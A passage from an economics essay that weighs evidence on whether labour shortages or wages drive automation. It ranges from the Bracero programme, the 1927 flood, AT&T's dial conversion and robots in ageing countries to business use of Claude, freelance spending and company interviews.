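San also compared different kinds of work. For harvesting, which took about half the labour hours in an average crop, each percentage point of foreign labour went with 3.1% more patents. For cultivating, which took about a quarter of the hours, it went with 0.9% more. San detected no increase for work on the soil, which took about 15% of the hours. This supports Acemoglu's prediction if machines for labour-intensive work are the most likely to replace workers.

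The new machines did not make up for the farmers' losses. Farmland in counties that grew the affected crops lost value relative to farmland in other counties in the same group of states, and it had not recovered by 1982. Farmers had acted in their own interest when they opposed ending the programme. Even when a shortage makes automation a firm's best remaining option, the firm may be no better off than it was with plenty of workers.

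San infers that if plentiful labour discourages automation, AI that replaces workers will make labour more plentiful and so weaken the case for developing more of it. That would limit unemployment from automation, provided wages fall far enough for people to be cheaper than the next machine.

### The Mississippi flood

When the Bracero programme ended, a harvester was already available. In an earlier case, the Mississippi flood of 1927, the most important machine was still some years away. The river broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. White planters, who depended on poorly paid Black workers and tenants, controlled many of the refugee camps. In some camps, guards beat Black refugees and forced them to work. Many families left for Chicago and other northern cities and did not come back.

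Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared flooded counties with dry ones in the same state, using 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by 14% in flooded counties relative to dry ones, and most of the gap lasted for decades. An engineering magazine reported in November 1927 that in the districts that people had left, "farm-machinery salesmen have been busy".

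Mechanisation was slow after the flood. In 1930 the value of farm equipment in flooded counties had only recovered from the damage. By 1940 it was between 46% and 81% higher than in dry counties, depending on how far Hornbeck and Naidu allowed for differences in geography, but flooded counties still had only about four more tractors for every 100 farms. By 1970 they had about 62 more, but so much else had changed in the South by then that the flood cannot explain the whole difference. Tractors could plough and plant, but planters still needed many workers for the cotton harvest, and the mechanical picker did not spread until after the Second World War. Planters who had to keep workers for the harvest saved less by using tractors in spring.

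The gap in machinery between flooded counties and others widened over time, which suggests that owners were not just replacing equipment destroyed by the flood with something better. If they had been, flooded counties should have jumped ahead at once and then lost their lead as other counties replaced their own equipment. Owners also replaced their drowned mules and horses first. Hornbeck and Naidu also looked at counties near other large southern rivers that did not flood in 1927. These counties had resembled the flooded ones, but they saw no similar loss of Black residents or rise in machinery.

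After the flood, planters lost a group of workers whom they had been able to pay very little, partly because threats and the cost of moving had kept these workers from leaving. The total population hardly changed, since white newcomers replaced many of those who left. The study is therefore evidence about the price of labour more than about unfilled jobs. Machinery for the work before the harvest had been available for years, but planters had barely used it because workers were so cheap.

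Some employers delayed mechanising even after the flood. The Delta and Pine Land Company, one of the country's largest cotton plantations, tried tractors in the early 1930s but did not adopt them until the Second World War because it feared public anger over the workers who would lose their jobs. Land values did not clearly rise in flooded counties, so there is no sign that landowners gained from being forced to modernise.

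### More workers, fewer machines

If scarcity speeds up automation, a new supply of workers should slow it down. Lewis (2011) tested this in *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity*, using American factories that made metal products and equipment in the 1980s and 1990s. Immigrants, many of whom had little schooling, tended to settle where earlier immigrants from the same country lived. Some cities therefore gained many more low-skilled workers than others, for reasons that had little to do with local factories. Factories in those cities adopted much less machinery per unit of output than factories elsewhere, even though both had begun with similar plans to automate.

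*Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique* (Lewis 2005), an earlier working paper, uses government surveys from 1988 and 1993. Each covered about 10,000 factories and recorded which of 17 technologies they used, such as robots, automated inspection and automated handling of materials. With a ten-point increase in the relative supply of low-skilled workers, a typical worker's factory used about half a technology less, from an average of six. Some factories gave up technologies they already had.

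That effect is moderate, and differences in what the factories made could explain it. Cities with many low-skilled workers might attract factories whose products are hard to automate, in which case no firm would have changed its methods. Lewis found a similar result when comparing factories within narrow industries, though firms in the same industry can still make different goods. The measure also counts only the number of technologies a factory uses, so a factory with one robot scores the same as a factory with 50.

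*Labor Supply and Automation Innovation* (Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler, 2020) looks at inventions instead of purchases of machines. In the 1990s and 2000s Germany took in large numbers of ethnic Germans, mostly from the former Soviet Union, and the authorities decided where many of them would live. Migrants who choose for themselves tend to go where business is good, which makes it hard to separate the effect of extra workers from that of a strong local economy. Regions that received more of these workers produced fewer automation patents, mainly in industries that employed many low-skilled people. Plentiful labour reduced the pressure to automate, as it had in the American cities.

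Both cases show that the number of low-skilled workers affects how much firms automate, but neither involves a shortage in the sense of unfilled jobs. The finding is consistent with the argument that scarcity drives automation, but also with firms merely comparing the price of a worker with the price of a machine.

### Ageing and robots

Proponents of the shortage argument mention ageing more than any other form of scarcity. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) found that countries that aged faster added more robots. They measured ageing by the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55, and compared its growth with the growth in robots between 1993 and 2014. A ten-point rise in the ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per 1,000 workers, compared with an average increase of three over the period. In 2014 the United States had 8.4 industrial robots per 1,000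 industrial workers, while Japan had 13.8, Germany 17.1 and South Korea 19.7. All three were ageing faster than the United States.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that differences in ageing accounted for about 35% of the variation between countries in robot adoption, and close to half of the variation when other automation technologies are included. They estimate that if the United States had aged like Germany, the gap in robot adoption between the two countries would have been half as large.

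They attribute this to a shortage of younger and middle-aged workers, who do most manual production work because it needs strength and dexterity. As a population ages, these workers become scarce and expensive. Several findings support this explanation. Robot use increased most in industries that relied on these workers and had tasks suitable for automation. Ageing had no similar effect on the use of computers or hand-operated machine tools, which do not replace production workers in the same way. Current and future ageing predicted robot adoption, but past ageing did not, which is consistent with firms buying robots for the workforce they will have.

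Rich countries differ in many ways besides ageing, so comparing a limited number of them cannot rule out every other explanation. For instance, most large robot manufacturers are based in Germany and Japan. Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted ageing from past birth rates, because automation might affect who migrates to a country. They also compared parts of the United States, which share the same national policy, and found more companies that install robots in the parts that were ageing faster. Ageing probably matters a good deal, but the 35% figure is less certain than it looks, and other causes would still explain most of the variation.

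Ageing made factory workers scarce, and it made carers scarce too because more people needed care. The robots went into factories, where engineers already knew how to build machines for the work. Acemoglu and Restrepo stress that their result does not come from automation in services.

Ageing countries also developed more automation technology and exported it to the rest of the world. This weakens the link between where workers are scarce and where machines are used. A shortage of factory workers in Germany may explain why someone designed a robot, but a factory elsewhere with plenty of applicants can buy the same robot if it is cheap enough.

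### Whose labour is expensive?

So far the scarce workers have mostly been low-paid or in manual jobs, whereas employers who look to AI often complain about a lack of engineers, nurses or accountants. In *Automating Labor*, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues (2019) examined the effects of low-skilled and high-skilled wages separately. They identified automation patents among patents for machinery, and used wages in the countries where each inventing company did business to estimate what its customers paid their workers. Companies patented more automation when low-skilled wages rose in those countries, and tended to patent less of it when high-skilled wages rose.

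The likely reason is that factory machines replace operators but need technicians and engineers. A machine saves a firm more money when operators' pay rises, but it costs more to run when technicians' pay rises. A shortage of skilled people could therefore slow automation. AI may differ, because it can do some of the technicians' and engineers' tasks. But the finding is a reason not to assume that every shortage encourages automation, especially when a firm cannot find people to install and check the new system.

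Robert Allen's *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) argues that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain in large part because wages were high there. British labour was expensive compared with capital and coal, so it was worth inventing and buying labour-saving machines that would have lost money in countries with lower wages. One of Allen's main examples is the spinning jenny, which let one person spin several threads at once.

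Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider disputed this in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019). They collected records of what employers paid hand spinners, most of whom were women and children working at home, and found that pay was low and did not rise sharply before the machines arrived. If so, inventors did not mechanise spinning to escape high wages. Allen has defended the original argument, and the two sides still disagree about how much a spinner could earn in a full week and how typical the surviving records are.

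Spinning was among the first work that machines took over on a large scale. If Humphries and Schneider are right, the workers replaced by the machines were poorly paid. The machines would still have been profitable, because spinning by hand took an enormous number of hours. But Britain's generally high wages would then be a weak explanation for why spinning was automated so early.

### Two tasks in one field

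Most of these comparisons are between states, counties, cities, countries or crops. They can show that a place with fewer workers gets more machines than it otherwise would have, and for California's tomatoes the effect was large and fast. But an employer deciding where to use AI chooses between tasks within one firm. A rise in robots in an ageing country does not show which tasks its factories automated, or whether those tasks were the hardest to staff.

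San's comparison of harvesting with work on the soil comes closest to showing whether inventors followed the worker shortage, because it looks at different tasks within the same crop. But harvesting employed most braceros and also took the most hours, so inventors would have worked on harvesters whether they were following the shortage or just looking for the largest wage bill.

Sugar beet is a more useful comparison, although Clemens and colleagues did not make it. Growers needed workers to thin and weed the young plants and to harvest the crop. By the early 1950s nearly all of them harvested by machine, even though they could still hire braceros. Engineers had shown by 1943 that machines could thin and weed too, yet only about 40% of farms used them for this when the bracero programme ended. These machines worked badly when plants came up in clumps, so growers first needed seed that grew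 more evenly. The same farms drew on the same supply of workers for all these tasks, so the difference in timing had more to do with how well the machines worked than with a shortage of workers.

The history of cotton is similar. Machines picked 8% of the main type of American cotton in 1950 and 78% in 1964, so most of the change came while braceros were still arriving. Mechanical picking was technically possible from the 1920s, but it became practical only with cotton plants that ripened evenly, chemicals that controlled weeds, and gins (the machines that separate fibre from seed) that could handle machine-picked cotton. Historians generally agree that braceros slowed the change and that their departure sped it up.

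The size of these shocks also matters. The states most dependent on braceros lost about a third of their seasonal farm workers within a few years. Few employers who report a shortage today face a loss that large. If the shortage had been as small as in Hungarian industry, where 2% of posts are vacant, farmers would have bought far fewer tomato harvesters.

AI is also less specialised than the machines in these studies. A tomato harvester can only harvest tomatoes, so a company that wanted to profit from the shortage of tomato pickers had to build a machine for that work. A general AI model can draft a nurse's notes or answer a billing query, whichever shortage or business opportunity led to its development. Worker shortages may therefore have less influence over where firms use AI than they had over where farmers used harvesters.

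## Which work did earlier machines take over first?

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network for much of the twentieth century, spent decades replacing its operators with machines, one town at a time. The operators did much the same job everywhere, AT&T made the machines itself, and it complained of a shortage of operators. The order in which it converted its exchanges therefore shows whether it installed machines first where workers were scarce or where machines saved the most.

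### Ninety years to replace an operator

In early telephone exchanges, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, a task known as call switching. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do this in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting Strowger's calls. With later versions, callers turned a dial on their telephone and the machine made the connection.

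Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used AT&T's archives to find out why the company took so long to adopt dial telephones. AT&T installed its first ones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. About 32% of its telephones were on the dial system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last exchange changed over in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island, California, which had about 2,000 residents.

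When AT&T tested the machines in the early 1900s, they offered no real savings and no better service than operators did. By 1917 the machines had improved, and AT&T's engineers expected them to reduce the number of operators in large cities by 70% to 80%. The engineers recommended the machines for cities with several exchanges and advised smaller places to keep their operators.

### Big cities first

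Feigenbaum and Gross dated most conversions to dial using old local newspapers, which told readers when to start dialling. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least partly changed to dial. The share was 79% for cities ranked 51 to 100, 31% for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest.

Large cities were harder to serve by hand because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. Q subscribers have Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, or about half a million for 1,000 subscribers and 50 million for 10,000. Operators in large cities had to learn more switchboard positions and pass more calls to colleagues. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual service rises in proportion to possible connections, so a city with ten times as many subscribers would save about a hundred times as much by using the machine.

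This probably overstates the advantage of large cities. According to industry figures reported by Feigenbaum and Gross, telephone companies employed 15.5 people per million calls in 1902 and 12 in 1917, although the number of telephones had grown almost fivefold and nearly all exchanges were still manual. But even if each call had cost the same everywhere, a large exchange could have spread the fixed cost of the machine over more calls.

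Some small independent telephone companies adopted Strowger's machine much earlier than AT&T did, especially in rural areas where it was hard to provide service around the clock. This fits the scarcity argument better, because the machine could connect calls when no operator was on duty.

### The shortage of operators

AT&T's records list three reasons for automating: the complexity of manual service, a limited supply of operators and their rising wages. According to an internal memo from 1930, the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities if it kept growing at the same rate. AT&T partly caused the shortage by hiring almost only white, American-born women and preferring high school graduates of about 18 who lived with their families. Up to 40% of operators left each year.

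Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that AT&T automated sooner in cities where more young women already had jobs. That pattern would be expected if the shortage had determined where AT&T automated first. Before a city converted, young women's employment was not rising, but the share of them who worked as operators was growing quickly. This suggests that AT&T's own growth, more than a general lack of workers, was making operators hard to find.

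The employment rate is only a rough measure of worker scarcity, and Feigenbaum and Gross had no count of unfilled operator jobs. Comparing cities also cannot show whether a nationwide shortage led AT&T to start automating when it did. A shortage may well have done so, since the company's engineers mentioned the problem in 1917. But a city's size explains far more about when it converted than its supply of workers does.

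### One task connected to all the others

Integration costs explain much of the delay. Operators also timed calls, wrote the tickets used for billing and helped callers who were lost, so AT&T had to find other ways to do all of this. It also needed new telephones, new directories and sometimes new buildings. Telephone numbers used to start with an exchange name, which customers could not enter on a dial with only digits, so AT&T added letters. It used demonstrations, radio announcements and short films to teach customers how to dial. Preparing each exchange took two to three years, although the final changeover took only minutes.

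Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm might not automate such a task without automating other tasks too. Each activity, such as billing, requires both its own task and call switching. Automating either task lowers the activity's cost by α/2, and doing both by hand or both by machine lowers it by β.

Suppose an activity would cost $1 before any savings. Using machines for both tasks saves $0.30 (α), and doing both tasks in the same way, whether with people or machines, saves $0.20 (β). The activity then costs $0.80 if people do both tasks and $0.50 if machines do both. If a machine takes over only the switching, the firm saves $0.15 but loses the $0.20 saving, so the cost rises from $0.80 to $0.85. The firm may therefore keep its operators for years, even though a good switching machine exists, until it can change the rest of its work too. Neighbouring steps go to AI together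 for a similar reason.

AT&T had a reason to buy machines because regulators let it charge more when it invested more, although being a regulated monopoly might have given it less reason to cut costs. Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, were just as slow to automate. Both opened their first automatic exchange in 1912. Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976, and Australia closed its last in 1991.

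### What happened to the operators

Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that in cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% after a city converted to mechanical switching. The machines took over local calls, which were the simplest part of the job. Exchanges still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and tended to use older, more experienced women.

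These jobs had made up about 2% of employment among young, white, American-born women. Even so, women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as those before them, because more of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Young women's employment did fall in some cities, including those that the Great Depression hit hardest.

Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them from one census to the next using online family trees, which show women's surnames before and after marriage, and compared them with similar working women in the same neighbourhood. Ten years later, operators whose city had converted were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those whose city had not. Among those who had been over 25, operators in converted cities were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who kept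 working were more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

Automation can eliminate filled jobs even when an employer is short of workers. AT&T was complaining of a worker shortage, yet many of its operators lost their jobs when it automated. A company can be short of workers across its network and still not need those at a particular exchange once the machine is running there.

### Tasks that follow rules

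Computers were used for many more kinds of work than the switching machine was. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked which tasks computers took over. Restrepo credits the three with the idea of modelling automation task by task.

Autor, Levy and Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, meaning those a programmer can write down as explicit rules. Bookkeeping and repetitive assembly are examples. Nobody could write down all the rules for diagnosing an illness or managing staff, so computers mostly helped people there. They had little effect on non-routine physical work such as cleaning. The three also put truck driving in this last group, which shows that the boundary between what computers can and can't do moves as technology improves.

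In their model, computers and routine workers are interchangeable. Let R be the amount of routine work that people do, C the amount that computers do and N the amount of non-routine work. Output is then:

(R + C)^(1−a) × N^a

If a computer can do an hour's worth of routine work for $10, no employer will pay a clerk more than $10 for it. As the price of computers falls, the clerk's wage falls too, even if clerks are scarce.

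Worker shortages still have some effect in this model. If some clerks retire and nothing else changes, firms replace their work with an equal amount of computer work. A shortage of managers or cleaners has no such effect.

Autor, Levy and Murnane tested the theory by combining US government descriptions of the work in each occupation with employment data from 1960 to 1998. Routine work began to decline in the 1970s, and it declined most in the industries that adopted computers fastest. The strongest evidence for the theory is that the industries that relied most on routine work before computers were common later invested the most in them, since computers cannot have caused that earlier reliance.

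The data do not include unfilled jobs, so they cannot rule out that some employers bought computers because they lacked clerks. But a general shortage is unlikely to be the explanation, because large numbers of women were entering paid work in these decades and many of them took office jobs.

### When the law raises wages

A higher minimum wage makes low-paid workers more expensive without making them scarce. If anything, more people apply for the jobs. Minimum wage increases are therefore useful for separating the effect of wages on automation from the effect of shortages.

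In *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs* (2019), Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan studied increases in American states' minimum wages. After the increases, employment fell in low-wage jobs that consisted largely of routine mental tasks, such as cashiers' work, but not in those that were mainly routine physical work or non-routine work. Other low-wage jobs grew, so few people ended up out of work, but workers who had held the routine mental jobs lost pay relative to others.

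The decision rule would predict this difference. Suppose the minimum wage rises from $8 to $9 an hour. A checkout machine that costs $8.50 for each hour of work it replaces becomes worth buying, but a cleaning robot that costs $30 does not.

Aaronson and Phelan inferred automation from the kinds of jobs that disappeared rather than by counting machines, but a shop might also employ fewer cashiers by letting queues get longer. Grace Lordan and David Neumark, in *People Versus Machines* (2018), found that minimum wages reduced low-skilled workers' employment in automatable manufacturing jobs too. Routine physical work may therefore be less safe than Aaronson and Phelan's results suggest.

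### Jobs that pay more than the alternatives

Employers can also pay high wages because of a union contract or licensing rule, or to keep staff motivated. Economists call this extra pay, above what the same worker could earn elsewhere, a rent. The term excludes higher pay for specialised skills or unpleasant work. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that firms have a particularly strong reason to automate jobs that pay rents.

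Suppose a factory pays a welder $27 an hour, although the welder could earn only $20 elsewhere. A robot that does the work for $24 saves the factory $3 an hour. But the economy now spends $24 on the robot and gains only $20 worth of work from the welder in another job, so it loses $4 an hour. If the factory had paid the welder $20, it would not have bought the robot.

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and immigrant status, and estimated what share of each group's tasks firms had automated between 1980 and 2016. They based these estimates on how much robots, software and specialised machinery had reduced labour's share of income in each of 49 industries, and on which groups did the routine work there.

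They estimated rents in two ways, one of which compares people within the same group. The lower-paid members probably earned no rents, so any fall in their pay should reflect weaker demand for the whole group. For every 10% of its tasks that a group lost, pay at the 30th percentile (the level that 30% of the group earn less than) fell by about 15% relative to other groups. Higher earners lost more, which lowered the group's average pay by a further 3.7%. An extra 3.7% loss from automating 10% of tasks implies that the automated jobs paid about 37% more than the alternatives.

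The other way is to check whether automation moved people out of jobs that showed signs of paying rents.

| Evidence of a rent | Estimated extra pay in the automated jobs |
|---|---|
| Larger pay losses among a group's higher earners | 37% |
| Industries and occupations that paid similar people more in 1980 | 39% |
| Pay cuts for people who lost a job and found another | 20% |
| Few people leaving for another job | 28% |
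| Few people quitting into unemployment | 45% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo's central estimate is 35%. Allowing for differences in working conditions reduced the first figure to 28% and hardly changed the next two. Industries with higher rents also automated more. Weak evidence suggests that automation removed more rents in the earlier years, as one would expect if firms started with the jobs that paid the highest rents.

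They attribute 52% of the rise in wage inequality between the groups to automation, including 10 percentage points from lost rents. Automation's cost savings raised productivity by about 3% over the period, but moving workers out of high-rent jobs cancelled 60% to 90% of that gain.

The productivity estimate is less reliable than the finding that automated jobs paid rents. It assumes that every kind of automation cut costs by 30%, a figure from industrial robots. If the savings were greater, the lost rents would look less important. Several different measures support the finding about rents, although they all depend on the same estimate of which groups' tasks firms automated.

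Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities with unionised telephone operators were more likely to convert to mechanical switching by 1940, which could mean that bargaining power encouraged automation. But city size had nearly ten times as much explanatory power as any other characteristic.

### Are high wages and shortages the same signal?

Scarcity sometimes makes workers expensive, so a supporter of the scarcity argument could reply that firms automating expensive work are responding to scarcity. In Arrow and Capron's theory, a shortage of engineers raises their pay, and the decision rule gives a dollar of wages the same weight as a dollar of shortage cost.

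Workers with scarce skills who lose their jobs should be able to find similar pay elsewhere, because other employers need them. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found that automation removed jobs whose workers typically took a pay cut when they lost them. Some of that cut may reflect skills that were useful only to the old employer. These jobs' low quit rates are harder to explain by scarcity, because competing employers usually try to hire scarce workers away. In their model, there are always more people who want high-rent jobs than there are openings.

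Minimum wage increases separate the effect of higher wages from that of worker shortages more clearly, because the law raises pay without reducing the number of applicants. A shortage can also leave wages unchanged, as it did when the braceros left American farms and growers could replace them with machines.

The reason labor is expensive hardly matters to the firm, but it matters a great deal to workers. If their jobs disappear, an engineer with scarce skills has other offers, whereas a well-paid welder may have to accept $7 an hour less.

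In some firms it is hard to tell a shortage from a distorted wage. A care home that must raise everyone's pay to hire one more carer would report a shortage, even though its carers earn no more than they could elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that employers in this position also have an incentive to automate more than is good for the economy.

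## Which tasks do businesses give to generative AI first?

Generative AI produces text, code or other material on request, so a business that pays for it can use it for thousands of tasks. AI companies keep records of what their customers ask for, and payment companies can see which services firms stop buying. These records rarely show whether a job was hard to fill, but they do show which tasks firms chose and whether those tasks had anything in common besides a lack of workers.

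### A million requests to Claude

Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use its model Claude for. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) was the first in the series to cover businesses. It used a random sample of 1 million transcripts from August 2025, each containing one request and Claude's answer. The transcripts came from customers who use Claude through its application programming interface (API), which lets a company's own software send requests to the model. The company pays for each token, a small piece of text, that the model reads or writes. Claude then matched each transcript to a task on the American government's list of what workers in each occupation do.

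About 44% of the transcripts matched tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs, mostly programming, although only about 4% of American workers have such jobs. Office and administrative tasks came next with roughly 10%. Customers also used Claude to write marketing material (4.7%) and to process business and recruitment data (1.9%). The least popular 80% of tasks made up only 10.5% of the traffic. Appel and colleagues suggest that a single obstacle can keep a task unpopular, such as data that the firm cannot reach or a missing legal approval.

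Appel and colleagues classify 77% of the transcripts as automation, meaning the customer gave Claude a task to complete, sometimes with corrections along the way. They classify 12% as augmentation, meaning the customer used Claude to learn something, check some work or refine it step by step. Among people using Claude's website, the split was nearly even.

The 77% is a share of requests, not jobs. If an insurer's software sends Claude a claim to summarise, and a clerk reads the summary before deciding whether to pay, the transcript counts as automation even though the clerk still does much of the work. Requests sent by software also tend to look like automation, whatever the firm's reason for using AI.

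Anthropic's records are an imperfect guide to how businesses in general use generative AI. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so coding probably makes up a larger share of the records than of business use overall. The sample comes from customers who account for about half of Anthropic's direct API traffic, and it leaves out firms that buy Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon. Many API customers are software firms selling to others, so a transcript about a hospital's bills may come from a start-up that employs no billing clerks. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that Anthropic also has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary.

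The general pattern does appear in data Anthropic did not collect. In a Census Bureau survey that Appel and colleagues cite, one in four American firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI in August 2025. That was about ten times the rate among hotels and restaurants. Hotels and restaurants usually have a larger share of unfilled jobs than the average employer, but most of those jobs involve cooking, cleaning or serving.

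### Why expensive requests are popular

Appel and colleagues found that firms used Claude more for tasks that needed more tokens and so cost more, the opposite of what one might expect if firms automated whatever was cheapest. Computing tasks, for example, cost over 50% more per request than sales tasks, but customers used Claude for them far more. Across occupational groups, a 1% higher cost went with 3% more use (an elasticity of 3).

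Programming differs from sales in many ways besides cost, including how good Claude is at it. Appel and colleagues therefore also compared tasks within the same broad occupational group for which people used Claude in similar ways. Among these, a 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use. So higher prices reduce use, but only weakly. If the same relationship held for large changes, halving the cost of a task would increase its use by only about 22%.

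Appel and colleagues call this estimate preliminary. It also covers only tasks for which customers already used Claude. Tasks so expensive that nobody tried them are missing from the data, so the true effect of cost may be larger.

They conclude that Claude's abilities and the value of automating a task matter more than the cost of using Claude. This is evidence against the idea that firms start with whatever costs least to automate, but they may still look for the largest net saving. Suppose an hour of sales work would take $1 worth of tokens and an hour of programming $1.50. If the salesperson earns $30 an hour and the programmer $60, AI saves the firm $29 on sales and $58.50 on programming, before the cost of checking the result. The firm would start with programming, even though the tokens cost 50% more. If the price of tokens doubled, the saving on programming would fall by less than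 3%. Ten minutes of the programmer's time to check the code would cost $10, far more than the tokens.

Getting the right information to Claude can be a much bigger expense. To reorganise part of a program, Claude has to read the surrounding code, which software firms usually keep in one place. To plan how to win over an important client, it would need the firm's sales records and what its salespeople know but have never written down.

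Appel and colleagues looked for signs of this problem in the length of the requests. On average, a task with ten times as much input produced only about 2.4 times as much output. Customers pay for every token they send, so they have a reason to leave out anything Claude does not need. Appel and colleagues infer that scattered information may limit firms' use of AI for complex work more than the model's abilities do. In the decision rule, gathering that information is part of the integration cost, F, which API records do not include. The weak effect of token prices is therefore poor evidence of how much the full cost of automation matters.

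### What changed by mid-2026

Anthropic (2026) reported in January that, by November 2025, computing had risen from 44% to 46% of API transcripts, and office work such as managing email, processing documents and scheduling had risen from about 10% to 13%. One transcript in ten was a request for Claude to fix software errors. The share of traffic from the ten most common tasks rose from 28% in August to 32% in November and 33% by February 2026. Models improved at many kinds of work in those months, but businesses mostly did more of what they were already doing.

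Anthropic (2026) reported in March that two newer kinds of API work had at least doubled their share in three months. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, and the other was automated trading and market monitoring. Neither kind of work is well known for worker shortages.

Anthropic also reported in March that the use of Claude had spread to lower-wage tasks, though mostly not because businesses had begun to automate low-paid work. The average task on Claude's website was one for which American workers earn $47.90 an hour, down from $49.30 three months earlier. The average fell mainly because more people were asking simple questions about things like sport and the weather, and because programmers were moving to the API. Among API customers, the average wage of the tasks had risen since the first report. In June Anthropic again found that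 its newest users brought lower-wage tasks than its highly technical early users, but this too reflects who uses Claude as well as what firms choose to automate.

Customers choose more expensive AI models more often for better-paid work. Opus, Anthropic's most capable line of models at the time of the March report, cost more per token than its other models. For every extra $10 per hour that workers earn for a task, Opus's share of API requests rose by 2.8 percentage points. The increase was about half as large on the website. The decision rule would predict this pattern, because a firm can afford to pay for a better model when the labour it saves is worth more.

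The June report found a similar pattern in how many tokens people used for work in Claude's chat and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Marketing managers earn $80 an hour and editors $37, and the managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. There were large exceptions, since some work needs only a short answer even when the answer is valuable. Pharmacists, for example, earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but the pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens.

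The share of API use that counted as automation fell sharply between November and February. The trade publication PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. That is plausible because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had come to make up a large share of the API sample. Claude Code splits a piece of work into many small requests, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks. A programmer might ask for a new feature and leave the agent to build it alone, but a request from the middle of the job, in which the agent revises its own code, could look like collaboration. If so, part of the fall came from AI working alone for longer, not from people becoming more involved.

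### From freelancers to AI subscriptions

Payment records show that the share of business spending going to online freelance marketplaces fell as firms started to pay for AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Ramp, an American company that handles payments for thousands of businesses and employs Stevens. It covers payments to freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, and to two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

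These firms could have stopped hiring freelancers for other reasons, so Stevens divided them into four groups by the share of their spending that had gone to the marketplaces before ChatGPT, and compared how the groups changed. The firms that had relied most on freelancers reduced that share by 15 percentage points relative to the firms that had relied on them least. They also raised their spending on AI earlier, and by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that they spent an extra 3 cents on AI for every dollar they no longer spent on freelancers. In the next group, the figure was 30 cents. Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

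The 3 cents and 30 cents are not the full cost of doing a dollar's worth of work with AI, because the data leave out the business's own labor. They don't include the time an employee spends writing an advertisement with ChatGPT instead of paying a freelancer, or the wages of any engineers who keep the AI tools running.

The estimates are also uncertain for other reasons. A rise of 0.8 points against a fall of 15 would suggest about 5 cents on the dollar rather than 3. Firms that spent heavily on freelancers in one quarter would tend to spend less later anyway, as their projects ended, and the heaviest users' spending was already falling from a higher level in late 2021. Stevens also starts the AI period in the third quarter of 2022, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November that year.

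Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu provide better evidence on timing in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), a study of job advertisements on a large freelance marketplace. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding fell by about 21% relative to those for work that depended more on manual skills.

Freelance writers were not scarce. Clients on these marketplaces can choose among people all over the world and usually get plenty of offers. But the work was very easy to hand over to AI. Clients already had to describe the task in writing, received a file that was simple to check, and could stop buying without firing anyone. Stevens suggests that the heaviest users of freelancers moved first because learning to use AI takes a fixed amount of effort, which is more worthwhile when there is more work for the AI to do.

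The scarcity argument can still apply to freelance work, because firms often hire freelancers for skills that nobody on staff has. A small company without a designer has a shortage of its own, even if thousands of designers are available online, and AI may appeal to it for that reason.

### What 58 companies did first

Firms' reasons are easier to learn from interviews. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies. The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the numbers do not represent the whole economy, and an AI company's customers are likely to be more enthusiastic about AI than other firms.

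Much of the work these companies automated was small and tedious. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers could classify about 100 pieces of software that people at the companies had built with AI. Of these, 80% automated work that staff used to do by hand, such as updating spreadsheets, drafting meeting notes and chasing documents, and 20% replaced existing software.

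*A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (发现明日产品的, 2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, describes a quality inspector at a chemical plant who had never programmed but used AI to write a program that monitors filtration. The inspector already knows the data and can see when the result is wrong, which removes much of the integration cost. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard in a similar way but gave up after working out the costs, because somebody would still have had to maintain the software even though it had become cheap to build.

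According to the same account, 55% of the uses with a clear benefit increased the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited employees. A firm short of workers would want more output from the same staff, but so would a firm with plenty of applicants if it could sell the extra output.

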